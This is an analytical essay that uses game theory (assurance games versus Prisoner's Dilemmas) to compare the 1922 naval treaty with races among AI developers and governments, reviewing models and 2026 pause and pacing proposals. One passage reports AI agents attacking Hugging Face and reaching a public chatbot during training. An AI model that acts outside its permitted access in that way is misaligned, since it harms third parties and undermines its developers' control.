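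When sides can arm by degrees, there can be many equilibria, two, or only one, depending largely on how easily a small lead becomes a victory. If the loss from being behind is 9 points multiplied by the square of the gap, a side that is a tenth behind loses only 0.09 points and saves 0.2 in weapons and danger. Each side would then keep cutting a little below the other until both reached zero, without any agreement. If even the smallest gap leaves a side completely defenseless against its rival, small steps are as risky as large ones. The students in Abbink and colleagues' experiment were closer to this second case, since half a rocket was enough to decide who would survive a strike.

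### More than two states

Many races involve several states. Suppose there are five, with the running example's payoffs, and one armed state can put the rest at its mercy. If each state treats the others' choices as independent, it needs to be about 97 percent sure that each of them will stay unarmed before it will do the same. Even if each state did stay unarmed with that probability, at least one would arm about 15 percent of the time. With ten states, each would need to be 98.5 percent sure of each of the others.

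These numbers are so high because they assume that the rivals choose independently and that a single defector is enough to end restraint. If all four rivals' choices depend on one event, such as a treaty coming into force, they will all refrain or all arm, and 87.5 percent confidence in that event is enough. If the other states can contain one armed state, so that restraint fails only when a second one arms, the confidence needed in each rival falls from about 97 percent to about 84 percent.

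Protecting the states that others might betray would help too. Jervis gives an example from the 1970s, when there was a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He argued that this would make them more likely to stay. Each was willing to stay if most others did, but nobody wanted to be among the last to leave, when property would fetch less. The guarantee raised S, so people had less reason to rush. (Jervis calls this a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, but the preferences he describes are those of an assurance game.)

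### The naval treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning new battleships. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that stopped the race. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The signatories agreed to build almost no new ships of these types for ten years and scrapped dozens of ships, some of them unfinished.

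The treaty had no inspectors and no court to enforce it, yet its limits held into the 1930s. That counts against the view that rivals without a common government must always arm. We would expect this result if the five countries had been in an assurance game and an agreement had moved them to a better equilibrium. Their behavior with cruisers also fits this explanation, because the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and the governments that had stopped competing in battleships began to compete in cruisers. General distrust or a general appetite for conquest would not explain why they showed restraint with battleships but not with cruisers.

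A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma explains all this equally well. Each government may have wanted to be the only one building battleships, but held back because the others would have noticed and resumed building. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so cheating would have brought only a short lead. To tell the two games apart, we would need to know what each government would have done if it had been certain the others could not respond, and no government was in that position under the treaty.

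Several other conditions made restraint easier. Battleships were very expensive, and governments with war debts had other uses for the money, which widened the gap between R and T. The treaty also raised S in the Pacific. Jervis quotes a historian who judged that after the American conquest of the Philippines, neither the United States nor Japan could protect its territories there without weakening the other's defences. The treaty froze fortifications and naval bases on many of the islands between them. This made it harder for either fleet to fight far from home, so Japan could accept three tons for every five American ones, evidently without being at America's mercy.

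Each signatory also did not need to be 97 percent sure that every other signatory would comply. Cheating by Italy would have mattered to France but hardly to the United States, so one defector would not have given all the others a reason to arm.

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. By then its government was much more expansionist than the one that had signed, which illustrates Jervis's warning that a government cannot bind its successors. Japan's preferences may have changed from those of an assurance game to those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, or Japan may have wanted a larger fleet all along and waited until it could risk breaking with the others.

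## Which game competing AI developers are in

Developers of advanced AI face a choice much like the choice of whether to arm. They can race, which means putting speed ahead of safety, or hold back. Most models of this choice have two players, usually the United States and China, who compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI means AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do, and superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all of it. R, T, P and S mean the same as before, with racing in place of arming.

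Unlike the players in the running example, an AI developer could lose control of what it builds and harm its rival as badly as itself, so one racer may be enough to endanger everyone. This lowers T, which makes racing alone less tempting, but it also lowers S, because a side that holds back could still die in its rival's accident. Researchers disagree about which game results.

### A prize and a shared risk

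Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. One country is certain to develop AGI first and receives A, while the other adopts the technology later and receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

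| Outcome for one country | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | (A + B)/2 |
| It alone races (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| Both race (P) | (A + B)/2 − c |
| It alone holds back (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c |

A country that races while the other holds back raises its average prize by G = (½ − x)(A − B), but it also brings on the cost c. The payoff from racing alone, T, is therefore above the payoff from mutual restraint, R, only if G is larger than c. In that case the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If c is larger than G, it is an assurance game, so the model contains both games despite the paper's title.

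Suppose the winner gets 10, the loser gets 2, and a slower country wins a quarter of the time. Then G is 2. If c is 1, the payoffs R, T, P and S are 6, 7, 5 and 3, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If c is 3, the payoffs are 6, 5, 3 and 1, and it is an assurance game.

In the assurance game, the trust threshold is G/c, or 67 percent when c is 3. Racing stays risk-dominant until c reaches 4, twice the value at which the better equilibrium first appears. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium no matter how large c gets, as mutual arming did in the earlier case where one armed side was as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one, which would change the game.

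They also assume that both countries have the same estimates. Suppose one government puts c at 1 and the other puts it at 3, and each knows what the other thinks. The first races whatever its rival does, so the second races too. Convincing only one government of the danger would not be enough to prevent a race.

In a second version, AGI might arrive in any round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. Each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 1, so racing alone is worth 1 point more than mutual restraint once AGI arrives. With a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving each round, restraint is still an equilibrium if it earns at least 0.11 points more per round than racing alone. With a 50 percent chance, it has to earn at least 1 point more per round. Profits from slower, safer development can therefore prevent a race while AGI seems distant, but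 they have to exceed the profits from racing by more as AGI gets closer.

### The case for an assurance game

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions that advocates of racing make: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They argue that the same assumptions make racing a bad idea. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own developers just as much if they lost control of it. And the few people who controlled the system could overpower their own country's other institutions.

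If these dangers are serious enough, a state would rather that nobody built superintelligence than build it alone. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for R, 2 for T, 1 for P and 0 for S, which put the trust threshold at only 11 percent. (Their table appears to have T and S the wrong way round, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did. The order here follows their text.)

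Elsewhere they give an example that points the other way. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. So it goes ahead. This is also an assurance game, since the United States would hold back if it were sure China would too, but it would have to be at least 90 percent sure.

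Katzke and Futerman expect imperfect verification to be enough, because they think a state needs less trust in its rival as the gap between the payoffs of mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. But the size of that gap doesn't itself determine how much trust a state needs before it will hold back. Greater danger reduces the trust needed if the state's own racing adds to the danger, because the state can then avoid some of it by holding back.

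*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the payoffs an advocate of racing might have in mind and changes them one at a time.

| Stage of the argument | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate's view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
| A race is more dangerous than advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
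| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100 percent |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33 percent |

P, the payoff when both sides race, is lower because racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and because countries that fear domination may start a preventive war. A lower P alone cannot turn the game into a stag hunt, because T, the payoff for racing while the other side holds back, is still above R, the payoff when both hold back.

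Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower T, the payoff from racing while a rival holds back, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate the rival. The rival could steal the leading system, learn from its outputs, or sabotage the data centres. Some advocates of racing expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control. With T equal to R, the payoff when both sides hold back, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but each side still has a reason to race unless it is certain that its rival will hold back.

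The last change, raising R from 3 to 5, therefore matters most. The higher value includes the benefits of joint safety research, agreed rules and checks on compliance. Two countries that slowed down without an agreement might not get these benefits, and in that case would be left with the payoffs in the third row. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may have left T too high. They lower it only to reflect doubts about domination, but a lone racer could also lose control of its AI.

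They take no position on whether a side should race against a rival that is certain to race. One reason is that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, P could be below S, and mutual racing would not be an equilibrium.

### Why finding two equilibria is not enough

The trust threshold depends on the exact payoffs, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to look only at their order. If R, T and S are 5, 3 and 0, racing is risk-dominant only if mutual racing is worth more than 2. They set that payoff at 1, which gives a trust threshold of 33 percent. Setting it at 2.9 would keep the same order but raise the threshold to 59 percent. The running example has the same order too, and its threshold is 87.5 percent.

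Which game competing AI developers are in depends on what winning is worth, how likely the winner is to lose control, and whether a second racer raises that risk. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0 points to each side. If one side wins the race and keeps control, it gains 10 points and its rival loses 10. If the winner loses control, both lose 100. When both race, each is equally likely to win. Assume for now that the chance of losing control is the same with one racer as with two.

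| Chance that the winner loses control | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0 | 4.5 | −5 | −14.5 | None (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
| 10 percent | 0 | −1 | −10 | −19 | 90 percent |
| 15 percent | 0 | −6.5 | −15 | −23.5 | 57 percent |
| 20 percent | 0 | −12 | −20 | −28 | 40 percent |

The game changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to an assurance game at about 9 percent, but racing stays risk-dominant until about 17 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is 12 percent could correctly say the AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma and still expect both sides to race.

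Advocates of racing often stress how terrible it would be to lose. In this example, the harm from losing affects how much trust the sides need. If the loser lost 50 points instead of 10, the threshold in the last row would rise from 40 to 67 percent. The harm doesn't affect which game the sides are in, because a side doesn't lose the race if it races alone or if both sides show restraint.

A second racer might add danger by making both sides cut more corners. In the last row, a lone racer has a 20 percent chance of losing control. If competition raised that chance above 28 percent, mutual racing would be worth less than −28, which is what a side gets by holding back alone. Each side would then do better to hold back, whatever the other did. This is the opposite of what people usually fear from competition, and it holds only if a side that drops out makes its rival more careful.

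### Whether racing pays at all

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects to inferring which game AI developers are in from how they behave. Many people are building AI as fast as they can, but this doesn't mean that speed serves their interests. She compares them to cities hauling in wooden horses before their enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city doesn't have a good enough reason to bring in the biggest horse just because other cities are bringing in theirs.

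Grace gives no payoffs, but her question bears on both payoff comparisons that define the game. She doubts that T is above R, and the last point also challenges the assumption that P is above S. But the Trojan horse comparison may make holding back look safer than it is. Soldiers hidden in a horse attack the city that let them in, while an AI that escaped its developers might also harm other countries, including one that had held back.

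*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026), a preprint, examines when a pause would serve a state's own interests. In its model, a state that pauses slows down to make its AI safe but can still win the race. If it wins, it is certain to keep control of its AI, whereas a state that wins without pausing has a 15 percent chance of losing control.

A safe win is worth 1. In the harshest version, a safe loss is worth 0, and losing control costs both states C. If the states start level and the better-placed one usually wins, a state that races alone wins 82 percent of the time. Their formulas then give these payoffs:

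| Cost of losing control (C) | R | T | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Assurance game, threshold 79 percent |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Assurance game, threshold 48 percent |
| 6 | 0.50 | −0.04 | −0.48 | −0.55 | Assurance game, threshold 13 percent |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pausing is always best |

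The better equilibrium appears once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Racing remains risk-dominant until that ratio reaches about 2.9, and stops being an equilibrium at about 8.9. The racing equilibrium can disappear here, unlike in Abraham and colleagues' model, because a second racer raises the chance of losing control from about 12 percent to about 15 percent.

The model seems to favour a pause strongly, since anyone who takes extinction seriously would probably put C far above 9. But it assumes that pausing removes all risk, which raises R. The 15 percent figure is also a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers that they note are uncertain. The result is less sensitive to this figure than one might expect, because in their model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed, so the temptation to race shrinks along with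 the danger. Lowering the risk to 5 percent raises the value of C at which the better equilibrium appears from 1.6 to about 2.9.

An unequal start can lead one state to race while the other pauses. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. If C is 2, the leader pauses even though it knows the laggard will race, because it prefers a 62 percent chance of winning to a higher chance that carries a risk of losing control. The laggard races because pausing would leave it with only a 12 percent chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". Reassuring the laggard would not change its choice, since it already knows that the leader will pause. If C were above about 3.6, the laggard would pause too.

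### Choosing how fast and how safely

Real developers can also choose how much risk to take. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states whose technical knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most capable version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A more capable version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

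Whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one depends on enmity, meaning how much each state minds the other's victory. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not gamble on a risky version of the technology, so the danger rises if it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is not far behind is willing to cut corners, and the danger falls if it catches up, although more enmity never makes the race safer.

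Safety research can also backfire, because states may respond to a safer technology by deploying a version they would have avoided before. Suppose research cuts the chance of disaster from a powerful system from 10 to 6 percent. If this leads a state to deploy that system instead of a weaker one with a 3 percent chance of disaster, the research doubles the danger. Stafford and colleagues find that further improvements always help once a technology is safe enough, and that this point comes sooner when enmity is high, since hostile states were already taking the larger risks.

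The same thing can happen in a two-by-two game. In the earlier table, research that lowered the winner's chance of losing control from 10 to 5 percent would turn an assurance game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both sides had been holding back, their danger would rise from zero to 5 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about safety research. They model two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once either firm's AI goes beyond what safety research can handle, and its likelihood never falls as the leading firm gets further ahead. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

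The firms can race at full speed, or they can "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research once they have reached the limit. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. When it is intermediate, both are equilibria. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. The middle range gets wider the more each firm's progress hurts the other, and it would vanish if neither firm's progress hurt the other.

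Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in the middle range. If the firms start level at the safety limit, pacing forever is worth 0.4 to each (as a multiple of its initial rate of profit) and racing forever is worth about 0.345. Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. The leader gets 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. This small difference is enough to keep the leader racing, even though both firms would prefer pacing.

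Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, because firms that stay within the limit can grow faster. But in Stafford and colleagues' model, safety research could make things worse by making a reckless choice less dangerous. A government that wants to encourage restraint would therefore prefer safety research that lets careful developers move faster.

Pacing works partly because each firm can see its rival speed up and respond at once. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop AI internally before deploying it, so that a rival notices only after a delay. Suppose the profit figures are the same and the rate of disaster beyond the safety limit is constant, set so that racing is again worth 0.345. A firm that broke away from joint pacing would get 0.345 if its rival noticed immediately. If the rival never noticed, the firm would get about 0.417, more than the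 0.4 from pacing. Secrecy can therefore restore the temptation to race alone that defines a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Openness doesn't help in every model. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, cited by Roussel and colleagues, teams that know too much about their rivals' progress skimp more on safety. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival's progress can punish a breakaway, so both firms have less to gain from one.

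In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster matters to a firm only as lost profit. A firm whose owners also cared about the other victims, or expected to be among them, would be more willing to pace. But the model's firms also know exactly where the safety limit is. Real developers may disagree about that, and a firm that thinks it is pacing may seem to its rival to be racing.

### An AI race in the laboratory

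In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race for money. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival technology companies, and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. A player also earned 1 point per round if both chose Safe, 2 if both chose Unsafe, 2.4 for being the only one to choose Unsafe, and 0.6 for being the only one to choose Safe.

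The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and neither player knew when it would end. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version.

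Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and each player makes the same choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe (R) | Alone Unsafe (T) | Both Unsafe (P) | Alone Safe (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60 percent | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90 percent | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The players do better if both are safe than if both are reckless once the maximum risk exceeds about 13 percent. At a maximum of 10 percent, they do slightly better if both are reckless, so there is no dilemma. The other two rows have the payoffs of an assurance game, with trust thresholds of about 68 and 3 percent.

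But the players could change their choice during the game, which makes cheating much more attractive. Against someone who always chose Safe, a player could choose Unsafe once and win the whole prize at a ninth of the maximum risk. Even if the maximum risk were 90 percent, this would earn about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. Two players who always chose Safe would therefore not be in equilibrium in any version of the game. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that safety was stable only when the maximum risk was 90 percent, among players who began with Safe and then copied the other's last choice.

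They had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. Their other main hypothesis, that a separate test of people's attitudes to risk would predict who chose Unsafe, was not supported either.

The clearest other pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds of choosing Unsafe next. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were ahead seemed less likely to switch to Unsafe than those who were behind, but this result is weaker because it was statistically significant only when the analysis took first-round choices into account.

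Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against treating the patterns as cause and effect. Copying a rival's last move also fits more than one game, since a player might do it out of fear in an assurance game or to punish cheating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

The experiment also differs from most of the AI models in who bears the danger. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied, so a rival's accident could not harm someone who chose Safe throughout. Grace's cities are in much the same position. The participants could lose a race, but they did not have to decide how to respond to a rival who might destroy them both.

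## How AI developers and governments have acted, compared with the game

It is hard to measure what AI developers want, but each game predicts different behavior. The prediction depends on what a developer expects from its rivals.

| Game | If it expects rivals to race | If it expects rivals to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Race | Race, unless someone enforces restraint |
| Assurance game | Race | Hold back |
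| Racing is too dangerous whatever rivals do | Hold back | Hold back |

As with states, we learn most from a developer's choice when the developer is confident about what its rivals will do. Few of the events of 2026 are that clear, partly because developers can also hold back a little. Even a company that wants to win will do some safety work, since an accident would set it back. A short delay may be all the caution that such a company finds worthwhile.

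### Pauses that no rival had promised to match

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said in a statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. If so, OpenAI held back without much confidence in its rivals, which fits the third row of the table, at least for a pause of that length.

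But OpenAI had other reasons to stop. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that TechCrunch tied the pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an AI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman as saying that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a push to secure its systems. A company whose systems break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers if it carries on, whatever its rivals do. It can pause for that reason and still be competing, like a carmaker that stops a production line to fix a fault.

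Anthropic's delay is a better test, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says no incident prompted it. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data.) Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. If a developer leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up half the lead.

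The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than that. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, which helps protect its own models from theft. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and offset some of the lost time. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion in its first public share sale, and it had a reputation for caution to protect. Its shares were up about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading can have many causes, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

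Regulation explains some of what developers do, though probably not this delay. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models' capabilities and risks. A company can meet those requirements without slowing down. Liability may matter more, since a developer that ignored a known weakness would find it harder to defend itself in court.

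Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help develop later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of everyone, so Anthropic seems willing to wait roughly four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too. This is consistent with an assurance game in which the developer also takes small precautions on its own, but a developer in a Prisoner's Dilemma would ask for the same law, because it also prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. To tell which game Anthropic is in, we would need to see whether it would also wait 60 days if its rivals did so voluntarily.

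At least one rival seems to have kept going. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), an anonymous and weak source, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. That fits a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also fits an assurance game in which Google did not expect the others to hold back for long.

### Offers to slow down together

In June Anthropic argued for a coordinated pause that others could verify (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment (Fortune, 2026).

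The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that they asked for preparations but did not yet ask anyone to change pace. Signing required little of them and committed no company to anything. The letter suggests that they would sometimes prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but players have that preference in both an assurance game and a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their request for "technical and governance tools" also fits both games. Tools that let each company see the others holding back might be enough in an assurance game, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma someone would also have to punish companies that didn't hold back.

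On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and left the other two until others would join.

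In a reply quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. We would expect players in an assurance game to match a rival's move, but Altman matched the one step that slows nobody down, since a company can admit evaluators and train as fast as before. Evaluators are useful more in the way that the inspectors discussed earlier are, by reducing the trust that restraint requires. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

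Anthropic followed through on its promise. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. Opening the company to outsiders produced evidence that its progress was speeding up. In November METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

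Antitrust law may also keep companies racing, whatever their payoffs. Competitors can break it by agreeing to limit what they produce, and Amodei thinks some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. But The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman wrote that labs could start coordinating without new legislation or an antitrust exemption. His example was "safety cases", explicit arguments for safety that OpenAI now prepares before training runs likely to make a model much more capable.

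By November the two companies differed on who should enforce restraint. OpenAI proposed shared standards for labs, so that cautious developers would not fall behind. Amodei proposed a law that would let regulators block the training or release of dangerous models. An agreement without enforcement can work if developers are in an assurance game, or if each can see a breach and respond. Amodei's preference for a law suggests that he expects some developers to race anyway, or that he thinks one defector would make the rest abandon restraint.

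### Washington and Beijing

Some leaders talk as if only winning mattered. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called in August for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes both remarks. Both men sound like dominant-strategy hawks, who would race whatever their rivals did, but a leader who was only afraid of coming second might say the same. Zuckerberg also has a commercial reason to oppose limits at home, because Meta sells AI.

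At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it is cheap talk, which could still build trust in an assurance game. But it covers internal controls and outside auditors, so every signatory could comply and still race.

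The United States and China have also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. Even two hawks would want this, because neither gains from a war that starts by mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up a hotline in 1963 while they continued to build missiles.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing at all. They do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they say that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be odd for a government determined to win a race. They worry that China will start racing if it comes to believe that the United States already is. The situation would then resemble Plous's perceptual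 dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint but believes the other is hawkish. However, this evidence is mostly about public behaviour, which would look much the same if there were a secret programme.

Amodei's proposals show how measures meant to make restraint safe can alarm a rival. He wants American developers to slow down without letting China overtake them, so he also supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the game, these measures raise S for the United States, because it loses less by holding back if its rival can't move quickly. They also make China more dependent on American restraint. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, as quoted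 in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### What counts as holding back

The 1922 naval treaty limited battleships by tonnage, but AI developers have no accepted unit for restraint. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Amodei uses the term to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, which he says does not require halting training. Altman uses it to mean accepting slower progress than might otherwise be possible. Someone could check the first kind of pacing against a date and a capability level, but to check Altman's they would have to know how fast OpenAI could have gone.

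OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure on 22 November. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can better understand and monitor what AI does.

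He admits that the measure has weaknesses. Developers train and test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Letting a model reason step by step can also make it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stop at the limit and keep improving its systems in other ways, much as the naval treaty's signatories turned to cruisers.

No other developer had agreed to the limit when Pachocki proposed it. Amodei later welcomed it as a step towards a common limit, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The article adds that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

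### Who could check

Even a well-defined limit would do little to build trust if rivals couldn't see whether a developer kept to it. OpenAI calculates its perplexity scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Anthropic's delay had already begun when Amodei announced it, and a rival could just as easily have sped up over the same weeks without telling anyone. As in the earlier model of two firms that can develop AI internally, such secrecy makes racing alone more tempting.

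The problem is worse between states. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. They leave open whether anyone could verify an international agreement to restrict superintelligence, and whether states would accept the monitoring required. They also expect better algorithms to let people eventually build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, so inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would miss more and more. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if limits on capabilities fail.

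IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity for them. This suggests that governments can't yet rely on existing methods. Embedded evaluators are probably the most practical method so far, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pace. They could work among companies that all admit them, but it is harder to imagine the United States and China letting each other's experts into their most sensitive projects.

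### Revenue, investors and staff

Weapons cost a government money, but AI earns its developers money, and going faster may earn them more. Suppose a side in the running example gets extra revenue from racing, whatever its rival does. Only the extra revenue matters, since a developer that delays its next model can keep selling the current one. This revenue raises T and P and leaves R and S unchanged. If it is worth 0.5 points, the trust threshold rises from 87.5 to about 94 percent. At 1 point, T equals R, and a side would need to be certain that its rival would hold back before it did the same. Between 1 and 2 points the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and above 2 points both sides prefer racing together to holding back together.

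A company is also influenced by groups with different preferences, whereas a player in the game has a single set. Investors may want growth, a government may want a national lead, and employees may threaten to leave if their employer becomes reckless. Amodei says competition for staff can favour caution. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. A rival might then adopt it to recruit engineers, without having changed its mind about the danger or about Anthropic's intentions.

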